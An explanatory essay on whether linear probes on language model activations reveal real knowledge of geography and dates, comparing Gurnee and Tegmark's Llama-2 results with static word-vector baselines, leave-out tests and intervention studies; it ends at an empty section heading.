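# Checking what language models learn from human text against evidence outside that text

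## What would it mean to check a language model's representations independently?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text, and many of the best-studied ones have trained only on text. Yet researchers can estimate where a city is from the numbers such a model computes for the city's name. They can estimate the year a historical figure died in much the same way. People disagree about whether this amounts to knowledge of the world or a very good summary of what others have written about it, and much of the disagreement is about how to check.

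Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for the geographic coordinates of places inside Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They took 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, keeping only those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Suppose the position they read out for Lagos is close to the correct one, about 6.5° north and 3.4° east. The correct position is also taken from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly part of the model's training text (its corpus), the human-written material it learned from, so the model's answer and the coordinates used to check it go back to the same pages.

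A model that matches Wikipedia's coordinates for Lagos has still learned something true, if indirectly, because those coordinates ultimately come from measurements and nobody seriously doubts where Lagos is. But if the entry had been wrong and the model had matched it, the same test would have counted the model's error as correct.

### From text to activations

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Given "the ferry crossed the lagoon to Lagos", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text continues with "Island" and the model gave that token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to raise it. Llama-2 was trained this way on about two trillion tokens, without being given a map.

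At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-2, the list holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token. If some combination of those numbers tends to be larger for cities further north, that combination represents latitude in the thin sense that it varies with latitude, but this doesn't settle whether it also refers to latitude.

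An older technique, the static word vector, gives each word a fixed list of numbers, which a program computes from the words that appear near it. The list doesn't change with context. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that "sharp" has the same static vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". These vectors record word associations, meaning the tendency of words to occur together for whatever reason. "Lagos" often appears near "naira" and "Yoruba", and "Oslo" near "krone" and "fjord", so these associations already contain a good deal of geographic information.

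### A probe on five invented cities

Researchers read a property out of activations by fitting a probe, a simple and usually linear predictor. The example below uses invented cities and activations of two numbers instead of several thousand, so readers can check it by hand.

| City | Activation | True latitude | Purpose | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | (1, 2) | 20 | fitting | 20 |
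| Brill | (3, 1) | 45 | fitting | 45 |
| Corvo | (0, 3) | 5 | fitting | 5 |
| Dunmere | (2, 2) | 33 | testing | 30 |
| Eskby | (1, 4) | 9 | testing | 10 |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant. Fitting it means choosing the weights and the constant so that the predictions match the known latitudes. For Arden, Brill and Corvo the solution is

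latitude = 10 × (first number) − 5 × (second number) + 20.

For Arden this gives 10 − 10 + 20 = 20, which is correct, as are the results for Brill and Corvo. These matches provide no evidence, because three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three cities. The test is whether the formula also gives correct results for the held-out items, Dunmere and Eskby, which the tester did not use for fitting.

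The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The probe misses Dunmere by 3 degrees and Eskby by 1, so its squared errors add up to 10. Guessing the average of the two true latitudes, 21, for both cities would miss each by 12, and the squared errors would add up to 288. R² is therefore 1 − 10/288, or about 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

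If we swap the labels, giving Arden a latitude of 45, Brill 5 and Corvo 20, a new probe again fits all three perfectly. But it predicts −20 for Dunmere and −135 for Eskby, which is not a possible latitude, and R² on the held-out pair drops to about −81. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turns this use of nonsense labels into a systematic method. Its control tasks attach random labels to words, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The paper defines "selectivity" as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity. More flexible probes often score well on both tasks, in which case the good score on the real task may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise.

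A real probe has thousands of weights per coordinate and plenty of room to fit accidents. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates. The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ.

### Three senses of "independent"

The word "independent" can attach to different parts of the table of cities.

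Independence may mean testing the probe on rows that were not used to fit it. Dunmere and Eskby are such rows, so the probe cannot succeed on them by having memorised their latitudes. Almost every probing study has this kind of independence. It does not make the test independent of the training text, since the model may have processed thousands of sentences about Dunmere before anyone fitted a probe.

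One check can test whether a probe on the model's activations scores higher than word associations alone would allow. Barenholtz replaces the activations with static vectors for the same names, fits the same kind of probe, and compares scores on the same held-out items. Whatever the static vectors achieve requires no processing of context. They are a low baseline, though, because each name or sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. A model that beats them may simply hold richer associations. The comparison can also underrate a model. *Conditional probing* (2021) considers a representation that captures some aspects of a word's part of speech but scores below static vectors, because ambiguous words are fairly rare and the vectors handle all the others. It is fairer to measure how much the representation adds to what a probe can already predict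 from the static vectors.

In the strictest sense, a check is independent only if the latitudes used to test the model, such as the 33 and the 9, come from evidence that did not reach the tester through the model's training text or that text's own sources. A fresh satellite reading taken in Lagos would qualify, but the encyclopedia entry would not. The two will agree closely for a well-mapped city, so the distinction matters where the written record is thin, out of date or wrong.

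A study can meet one of these standards and miss another. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their world-map result on held-out places, but they did not run static vectors on their own data, and their coordinates came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz added the comparison with static vectors but still checked the results against Wikipedia, and he acknowledges that some of his vectors were trained on it.

### Four claims that often run together

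"The model knows where Lagos is" could mean that the city's position can be decoded from the model's activations, that the decoded position is accurate, that the model uses the position, or that the representation refers to the actual city. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next.

Held-out probe scores bear on decoding, provided that something stands beside them for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks what a score of 87.8 would mean by itself, and the answer is very little, because probes can extract a fair amount even from a network with random settings. Philosophers and computer scientists sometimes put the claim in terms of mutual information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as

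I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the average surprise in learning X and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If X is latitude and Y the activation, any positive value means that the activation carries information about latitude. This is a low bar. *Conditional probing* notes that giving every sentence its own serial number preserves all the mutual information in the sentence, though the serial number is far less useful than a model's activation. So a claim that something is decodable is a claim about what a particular kind of probe can extract. Failure tells less than success does, as Yetman illustrates with a scavenger hunt: if a child can follow the clues an adult surely can, but a child who gets stuck proves nothing about the adult.

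A probe may also detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes could tell true statements from false ones in an earlier Llama model. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, to below chance for some probes. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original list.

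R² measures accuracy against the answer key, so a claim that the decoded values are accurate about the world needs an independent check on the key. A high score also depends on both the model's activations and the tester's knowledge. In the toy example, the 10, the −5 and the 20 all came from the tester, who knew the latitudes of three cities. The activations contained an arrangement, which the probe turned into degrees.

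Neither kind of test shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov stresses that researchers fit the probe after training the model, so the probe establishes only a correlation. In one experiment he describes, every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, which made the property useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the activations. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as expected. If a researcher shifts the activation for "Lagos" northward along the probe's direction, a model that relies on that direction should give different answers about the city's climate or its neighbours.

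On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Probes provide evidence about the first two conditions, and interventions about the last two. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to show why these conditions are needed. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who keeps to the highways, so a map can be useful without being accurate overall.

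A "world model" is an internal representation of a domain's states and their relations that the language model uses to predict or act. Calling a representation a world model therefore means claiming that the model uses it, which is a much stronger claim than that a coordinate can be decoded from it. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only "basic ingredients of a world model".

The remaining question is what a model's representations refer to. Yetman says explicitly that his argument does not decide whether they represent features of the world or only features of text. A representation's connection to the things it is about, rather than only to other words, is called grounding, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The most useful experiments test cases where evidence from text and evidence from the world differ, but interpreting even these results needs a theory of reference.

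### Text that people write for each other

Most of these worries are greater because the statements in training text are not separate measurements. People who write about the population of Lagos have mostly looked it up. A thousand pages with the same figure may all have taken it from one census table, or from one guess, in which case their agreement adds little to the figure's credibility. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists removing duplicates as a processing step, but filtering out repeated passages is unlikely to catch one figure restated in a hundred different sentences.

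People also leave things out of what they write. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their list of places leans toward the English-speaking world and includes many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things are written about and how often they occur. It affects both the training text and the test list, so a high R² over the whole list can hide poor results for places that few people describe.

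Writing conventions pose a subtler problem. Barenholtz looked for words whose static vectors track longitude and found that the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the names of western places lie closer to words tied to American universities and cities. A probe could therefore estimate longitude partly from spelling, using a pattern that is real but concerns how people write.

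When a model's training text and the tester's answer key share an error, only outside evidence can expose it. Suppose Eskby lies at 9°, but an old gazetteer printed 19°, and an encyclopedia and a dozen travel sites copied the mistake. The model learns from those pages, and the tester takes the answer key from one of them. The tester will then mark a probe correct if it returns 19° and wrong if it returns 9°.

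### Models that also train on images

All of this assumes that the model learned from text alone, and many current models did not. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra trained on more than a billion images as well as audio and video, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists images, audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro family. If such a model places Lagos correctly, it may have trained on a picture of a map, and no one can rule that out from the published summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries and gives GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

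A clean test therefore needs either a text-only model or a mixed model whose training includes a text-only stage. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text and only then adds images, so one could in principle probe the same model before and after. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) instead trains a single model on text and images together from the start, so there is no text-only stage.

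It is getting harder to be sure that a text-only model has no information from other kinds of data, such as pictures. OpenAI used synthetic data from its earlier models to train GPT-6 Astra. If another developer trained a text-only model on sentences from a model that had trained on pictures, those sentences could carry information from the pictures. Llama-2, released in 2023, is an old model by now, but the place and date experiments on it are still useful because its training text mostly predates the practice of training on model output.

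## Can places and dates be read out of a language model?

Researchers drew maps from text well before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) guessed that cities near each other turn up in similar newspaper stories. They sampled the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. Even nearby cities such as Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph, so the researchers used latent semantic analysis, which compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Words that appear alongside similar words then have similar numbers, even if they never occur together.

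They used those numbers to compute a similarity for every pair among 50 large American cities. Multidimensional scaling then placed the cities on a two-dimensional map, with similar cities close together. This map's correlation with the true map was 0.529 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.427 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.277 for the *New York Times*. Counting words in ordinary news prose therefore recovers some geography, but the resulting maps are poor.

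Such a sheet also has no compass, since turning it upside down leaves every similarity the same. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, raised this objection and took a compass from the text itself. Using static word vectors for 25 European capitals, they defined a city's linguistic latitude as

cos(city, North) − cos(city, South),

where cos measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for about 24% of the variation in this quantity. True longitude accounted for about 10% of the variation in the matching east–west score. They then asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities lay further north. True latitude was the better predictor of whether the students were right, but linguistic latitude was the better predictor of how fast they answered.

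The first transformer models did not improve much on this. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, fitted probes to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They fitted the same probes to shuffled coordinates and reported how much of the shuffled error the real probe removed:

1 − (error with true coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates).

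Linear probes removed 55.5% of the error with the larger BERT and 36.4% with GPT-2. With Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors, they removed 49.8%, more than with four of the five transformers. The probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, so they could usually find the right continent but little more. The paper calls the models' geographic knowledge "limited", but also reports that the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the small ones.

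### Six datasets and a larger model

Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the exercise with models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about two hundred times as many as the largest model in the 2021 study had. The list of world places was one of their six datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Source of the true values | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
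| World places | 39,585 | DBpedia | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | DBpedia and a census data site | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | City government's open data | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000) | 37,539 | A published dataset of notable people | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date, 1950 to 2020) | 31,321 | DBpedia | 0.788 | 0.885 |
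| News headlines (publication date, 2010 to 2020) | 28,389 | *New York Times* archive | 0.564 | 0.746 |

For every list they fitted the same kind of ridge regression to last-token activations. Its weights have an exact solution,

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and A and Y are again the activations and the true values. They chose the penalty strength λ by cross-validation within the fitting data, and the scores in the table are for held-out items.

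An R² of 0.911 still allows large errors. It leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained, so a typical miss is about 30% of the list's standard deviation. If the longitudes in a list had a standard deviation of 60 degrees, that would be a miss of 18 degrees, or roughly 2,000 kilometres at the equator. Because R² measures errors relative to the list's spread, New York is a harder test. The whole list fits inside one city, so a probe must tell neighbourhoods apart to score at all. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the low score to the obscurity of the places, many of which are schools, churches and housing blocks. New York's coordinates also come from a local authority, while those in every other place list come at least partly from an encyclopedia. The test cannot separate the effects of the small area, the obscurity of the places and the source of the coordinates.

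Scores rose smoothly through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of smaller open models, which did much worse than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's two trillion.

They also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 units. It scored 0.926 on world places, barely above the linear probe, and below it on New York. This suggests that a weighted sum of the activations can extract whatever they contain about position. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than they had expected.

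### Could the probe be supplying the geography?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the main worry about their result, which is that a model might represent only which country each place is in, and the probe might learn from its own training data where those countries are.

Suppose a model's activations contain three switches and no other geography. One is 1 for places in Norway and 0 for everywhere else, and the other two do the same for Nigeria and Argentina. Nothing in the activations indicates which country is furthest north. A tester who fits a probe to labelled places in the three countries might get

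latitude = 64 × (in Norway) + 9 × (in Nigeria) − 35 × (in Argentina).

Here is how that formula does on six cities that the tester kept back.

| City | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 64 |
| Tromsø | 70 | 64 |
| Lagos | 7 | 9 |
| Kano | 12 | 9 |
| Buenos Aires | −35 | −35 |
| Ushuaia | −55 | −35 |

R² on these six cities is about 0.96, higher than anything in the table of real results, even though the model does not represent how far north a place is and all three numbers came from the tester's labels. The probe places every city at the middle of its country, which is enough for an excellent score because the countries are much farther apart than the cities within each one.

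A tester can catch this by holding out a whole country. If all Norwegian places are left out, the Norway switch is 0 for every place used to fit the probe, and the penalty on large weights keeps the switch's weight at 0. The probe then puts Oslo and Tromsø on the equator. It would do better on a model with a real north–south scale, because it could learn the scale from Nigeria and Argentina and extend it to Norway.

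Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on every dataset, leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. They used this measure instead of distance because a 500-kilometre error matters more on the crowded American east coast than in Siberia.

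For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the data used to fit the probe included no places from the same country. For places in New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. The error on historical figures barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119, when the probe had no examples from their century. The country-switch explanation is therefore much less plausible for dates than for places, at least if it means a separate switch for each century.

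On the maps, the missing countries landed in roughly the right direction from the centre but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as "weak evidence" that the model has learned some spatial arrangement of its own and that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. They concede that it does not rule out a hierarchy of switches. If the example above also had a switch for "in Europe" and some Swedish and Spanish cities, the probe could learn a weight for Europe without any Norwegian examples. It would then place Oslo in the middle of the continent instead of on the equator. The error would go up but stay well below chance, which is the pattern Gurnee and Tegmark found.

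Another test left a whole type of item, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data, to check whether the model encoded the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes separately. The error did not change for historical figures and rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places. It rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put their dates largely in the right order, which suggests that it had shifted a whole category earlier or later.

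To leave the probe less room to memorise, they also reduced the activations to their first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and fitted much smaller probes to those. As they added components, the probes predicted the order of the places correctly long before they predicted the positions correctly. They took this as more evidence that the model represents how the places are arranged and the probe supplies the coordinates in degrees. That is reasonable, but a hierarchy of regions would also give a good rough order from a few components.

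They conjecture a structure close to such a hierarchy, in which the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. If so, the difference between having a map and representing which region each place is in depends on how fine the mesh is and whether the model has arranged the points relative to each other.

### Does the model use the position?

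These results show that a tester can extract places and dates from the model, but not whether the model uses them. To find out, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons, units inside a layer that each take input from the activation along one direction and add output to it along another. They found some whose directions nearly matched the probe's. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the output of one such neuron correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

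They then set that neuron to a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", where the next token gives the decade. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. The intervention had the expected kind of effect, but they tested it on only these three examples.

In a separate experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero and searched Wikipedia text for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mostly sentences about climate classifications. For another, nearly all of the ten worst cases concerned Europe. In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, which is about a sevenfold drop in probability on the usual natural-log scale. So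 the model's prediction there depended on the neuron. But this effect fits a neuron that signals a region at least as well as one that encodes a coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark also list only the worst cases, so we learn little about how much the neuron matters on average.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the representations of cities directly. They worked with two older models of under two billion parameters, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. Their method uses the probe as a guide: compute how the probe's error would change if each number in the activation changed slightly, move the activation a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. In symbols, each step replaces the activation h with

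h − ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error. After enough steps, the probe reads the city's position more accurately than before. Reversing the sign makes the position less accurate.

Chen and colleagues applied 80 such steps halfway through GPT-Neo and then had it complete a sentence naming the country a city is in. Making the position more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.0018, while making it less accurate lowered the share by 0.4959, to almost nothing. These numbers imply that the model started with only about half the answers right, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that it was already near its best and extra accuracy could not help.

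The large drop is also weaker evidence than it looks. Steps that increase an error can continue indefinitely, and after 80 of them the activation may no longer resemble anything the model normally produces. Random noise left accuracy unchanged in a related test, so the damage depends on the direction of the change, but a model can fail in many ways when a researcher changes its activations enough.

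In a more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues edited the model's representation of Tokyo so that the probe would place it in Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the position mattered, but the shift was too small to change the final answer. The scores also came from a classifier trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own choice of words. And an edit that moves a city toward South America on the probe's map may also strengthen a separate signal for "in South America", which would raise the scores for Argentina and Brazil for a different reason.

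A cleaner edit would change a city's position within its country and check the answer to a question that depends on that position, such as which of two towns is nearer to the city, but none of these experiments did that. Models that learn board games or taxi routes allow more precise tests, because the rules determine how each edit should change the model's output.

Similar methods work for the arrangement of objects as well as cities. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fits probes that assign each spatial relation a separate direction in the activations. If "above" and "below" turn out to be opposite directions, the geometry inside the model matches the meaning of the words. That would tell us something that a high score for country centres does not, because the tester's labels name the relations without marking any as opposites. Researchers can also push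 the activations along these directions, as Chen and colleagues did with cities.

### Getting an order from a few examples

Using far fewer labels is another way to limit what the tester contributes. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) use as few as two pairs of places in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. Their method needs only a text's embedding, the list of numbers that an embedding model returns for the whole text, so it works on commercial models whose activations are unavailable.

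To build a north–south axis, they take the embedding of a far-northern place, subtract that of a far-southern one, and add up the differences over the pairs:

d = Σ (p − q).

The score of any other place is the cosine similarity between its embedding and d. With two pairs of seeds and one of Google's embedding models, the correlation between score and true position was 0.796 for latitude and 0.941 for longitude over a list of well-known places. The scores give the order of the places and their rough spacing, but must be rescaled to give degrees.

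This partly answers the worry about countries. Four labelled places don't give a method enough information to locate a hundred countries, so most of the geographic order must already be in the embeddings. The Statue of Liberty was one landmark placed far from its true location, possibly because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

The test for dates used the State of the Union addresses of American presidents from 1988 to 2019, with three pairs of early and late speeches as seeds. The score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One model scored 0.79, which means it put about nine in ten pairs in the right order. An older OpenAI model scored 0.59 overall but 0.80 on speeches by Democrats alone.

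A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions might also produce some apparent order, so the researchers ran a control on a larger set of newspaper articles, from May 2020 to October 2025. They picked seed days at random and labelled them early or late regardless of date. If the signal is real, an axis built this way should put the other days in no particular order. The correlations were significantly higher when they kept the random days but labelled them correctly, so the order does depend on the dates.

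It is less clear that the axis represents time. It ordered days well when they fell between the seeds but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks how topics drift over a given period rather than time in general. Articles from 2020 and 2025 cover different topics, and an embedding can reflect that difference without representing time. In preliminary tests, the signal remained when Feuerstein and colleagues masked years, events and people's names, but they accept that jargon and grammar could still carry it. Barenholtz's comparison with static word vectors tests the same kind of explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

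### Newer models and distant years

Place probes still work on more recent models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model for the coordinates of a described place and fits a small neural network to the activations at each layer. Precision keeps improving toward the last layers, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's scores levelled off halfway through the layers. The prompt may explain the difference, because a model asked for coordinates is probably computing them in its final layers, while a model given only a place name doesn't need to.

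The most interesting result on dates is that larger models seem to squeeze distant years together, much as people do. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with three candidate measures of distance. One treats the years as plain numbers on a logarithmic scale and another counts how many digits differ. The third measures both years from a reference year R, which they set at 2025:

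d(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

for two years on the same side of R, with a plus sign between the logarithms if the years are on opposite sides. By this measure, 1600 and 1610 are about 0.02 apart, and 2010 and 2020 are about 1.1 apart, although each pair is separated by ten years.

The third measure fitted the ratings best in most of the models, and the pattern was clearer in the larger ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the word "year" with "number" in the prompt, the ordinary logarithmic scale fitted most models best, so the way models handle four-digit numbers doesn't fully explain the effect. They also estimated each model's reference year from its ratings, by finding the years that the ratings distinguished most clearly. This gave 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for the largest Qwen2.5 and 2010 for the largest Llama 3. They consider these estimates rough, so they kept 2025 as the reference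 year.

The compression also appears inside the models. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the examined neurons responded much more strongly to a year than to the same digits presented as a number. In one late layer of the largest Qwen2.5 model, the activity of these neurons followed the logarithm of the distance from 2025 fairly closely for past years (R² = 0.756).

The same model could plausibly produce both this result and Gurnee and Tegmark's, although they appear to conflict. Gurnee and Tegmark could read years of death across three millennia with a linear probe. But they fitted the probe to the names of people, with calendar years as the target, and a probe with thousands of weights can correct a good deal of distortion. Li and colleagues asked models to compare bare years without specifying a scale. If both results do hold for one model, a good R² for dates shows that the calendar can be reconstructed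 from the activations, but not whether the model itself treats years as evenly spaced.

Li and colleagues concluded that the compression is already present in the training text, because they found a similar uneven spacing when they computed the similarities between years in three separate embedding models. But the embedding models are also trained networks and could have introduced the same distortion themselves. A more direct test would be to count how often the corpus mentions each year and what appears alongside it.

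## How much of that is already in word associations?

Barenholtz ran his comparison with static word vectors on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, keeping their ridge regression and their division into fitting and held-out items. "New Orleans", for example, became the average of the vectors for "new" and "orleans". He tried three public sets of vectors: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. He also ran the probe on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, so that he could score everything on the same items. (The first version of his paper, from March 2026, included an analysis of 272 cities that he has since removed.)

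The word vectors accounted for 47% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death. Llama-2-7B accounted for 88% of the variation in both coordinates and 78% in year of death, in line with the original results. So more than half of the model's score can be achieved without a language model.

Some of the remaining gap might come from names the model has to assemble from several tokens. To check, Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input vectors, the fixed lists of numbers it looks up for each token before its first layer. These averages scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the public word vectors. The rest of the model's score must therefore come from how its layers process the tokens together.

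Part of that work may be identifying which place the name refers to. The vector for "orleans" reflects texts about both the French city and the American one, and averaging it with the vector for "new" doesn't separate the two. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia entity as well as for each word. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures that have an entity vector.

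| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
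| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors have nearly the same R² as Pythia on places, and their R² on dates is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. But their median error on places is larger. Pythia's is half theirs despite the similar R², which suggests that Pythia gets most places roughly right and a minority very wrong, since R² gives large errors heavy weight. Llama-2's is less than a third of theirs, so a probe on Llama-2 can put a place in the right part of a continent, which a probe on the entity vectors often can't do.

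The entity vectors also have two unfair advantages. They have separate entries for Birmingham in England and Birmingham in Alabama, whereas Llama-2 gets only the name. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the coordinates. Barenholtz calls the comparison an existence proof, meaning that fixed associations can support most of the score once someone has supplied the right referent, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 works that way.

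### What the country alone gives

Almost all the variation in the listed places' positions is between countries, as in the invented example with three country switches. Suppose a predictor is given only each place's true country and returns the average position of the places in that country that were used for fitting. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's. For historical figures, the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

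Barenholtz also applied this averaging to the predictions from Llama-2, replacing each predicted position with the mean of the probe's predictions for all places in the same country. This discards everything the probe had extracted about where a town lies inside its country, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. He concludes that Llama-2 outperforms word vectors mostly by sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Richer word associations could improve this sorting, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

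The conclusion is fair when judged by R², but R² could hardly have shown anything else. If countries account for 96% of the variation and two models both get the countries right, a model with a perfect map of every country's interior can score at most 0.04 higher than one with no such maps. Testing for knowledge of locations within countries requires a finer measure.

One such measure is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average. For the original probe on Llama-2, it was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Even Llama-2's figures are low, but ridge regression minimises the error over the whole list, where the distances between countries dominate, so the fitted weights will separate countries well even if they get the relative positions of towns within them wrong.

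Barenholtz therefore removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country label, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. This probe was useless across the whole list, with an R² of about 0.01, but within countries its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So Llama-2's activations contain a fair amount of information about which towns lie further north or east in a country, and the usual probe misses most of it.

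Some of this information is in word vectors too. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of activation at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. These word vectors therefore could not supply most of the ordering within countries, at least through a linear map. This is the best evidence in the comparison that Llama-2 has more than coarse sorting, though a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, and switches for states and provinces could produce some of that correlation. For dates, the correlation within centuries was just 0.13, so there is little to explain.

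### Leaving out a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving out one country at a time. Barenholtz instead left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation had a negative R² on both coordinates. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, the probe on Llama-2 missed their longitude by a median of 152 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Central Asia. The longitude error for Africa, which has labelled continents on both sides, was only about 17 degrees.

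Dates showed a similar pattern. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each one in turn. For the three middle periods, Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to its usual 101. For the earliest and latest periods, it was 509 and 337 years. GloVe was less accurate throughout, but it also did about as well as usual in the middle periods and badly at the ends. Both the model and the word vectors therefore support interpolation along the timeline but not extrapolation.

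The largest model in these tests has 7 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark's best scores came from a model ten times that size, and current models may well do better on a missing continent, so someone should run the same comparison on them. This kind of comparison cannot address causal evidence.

### Pain and emotion

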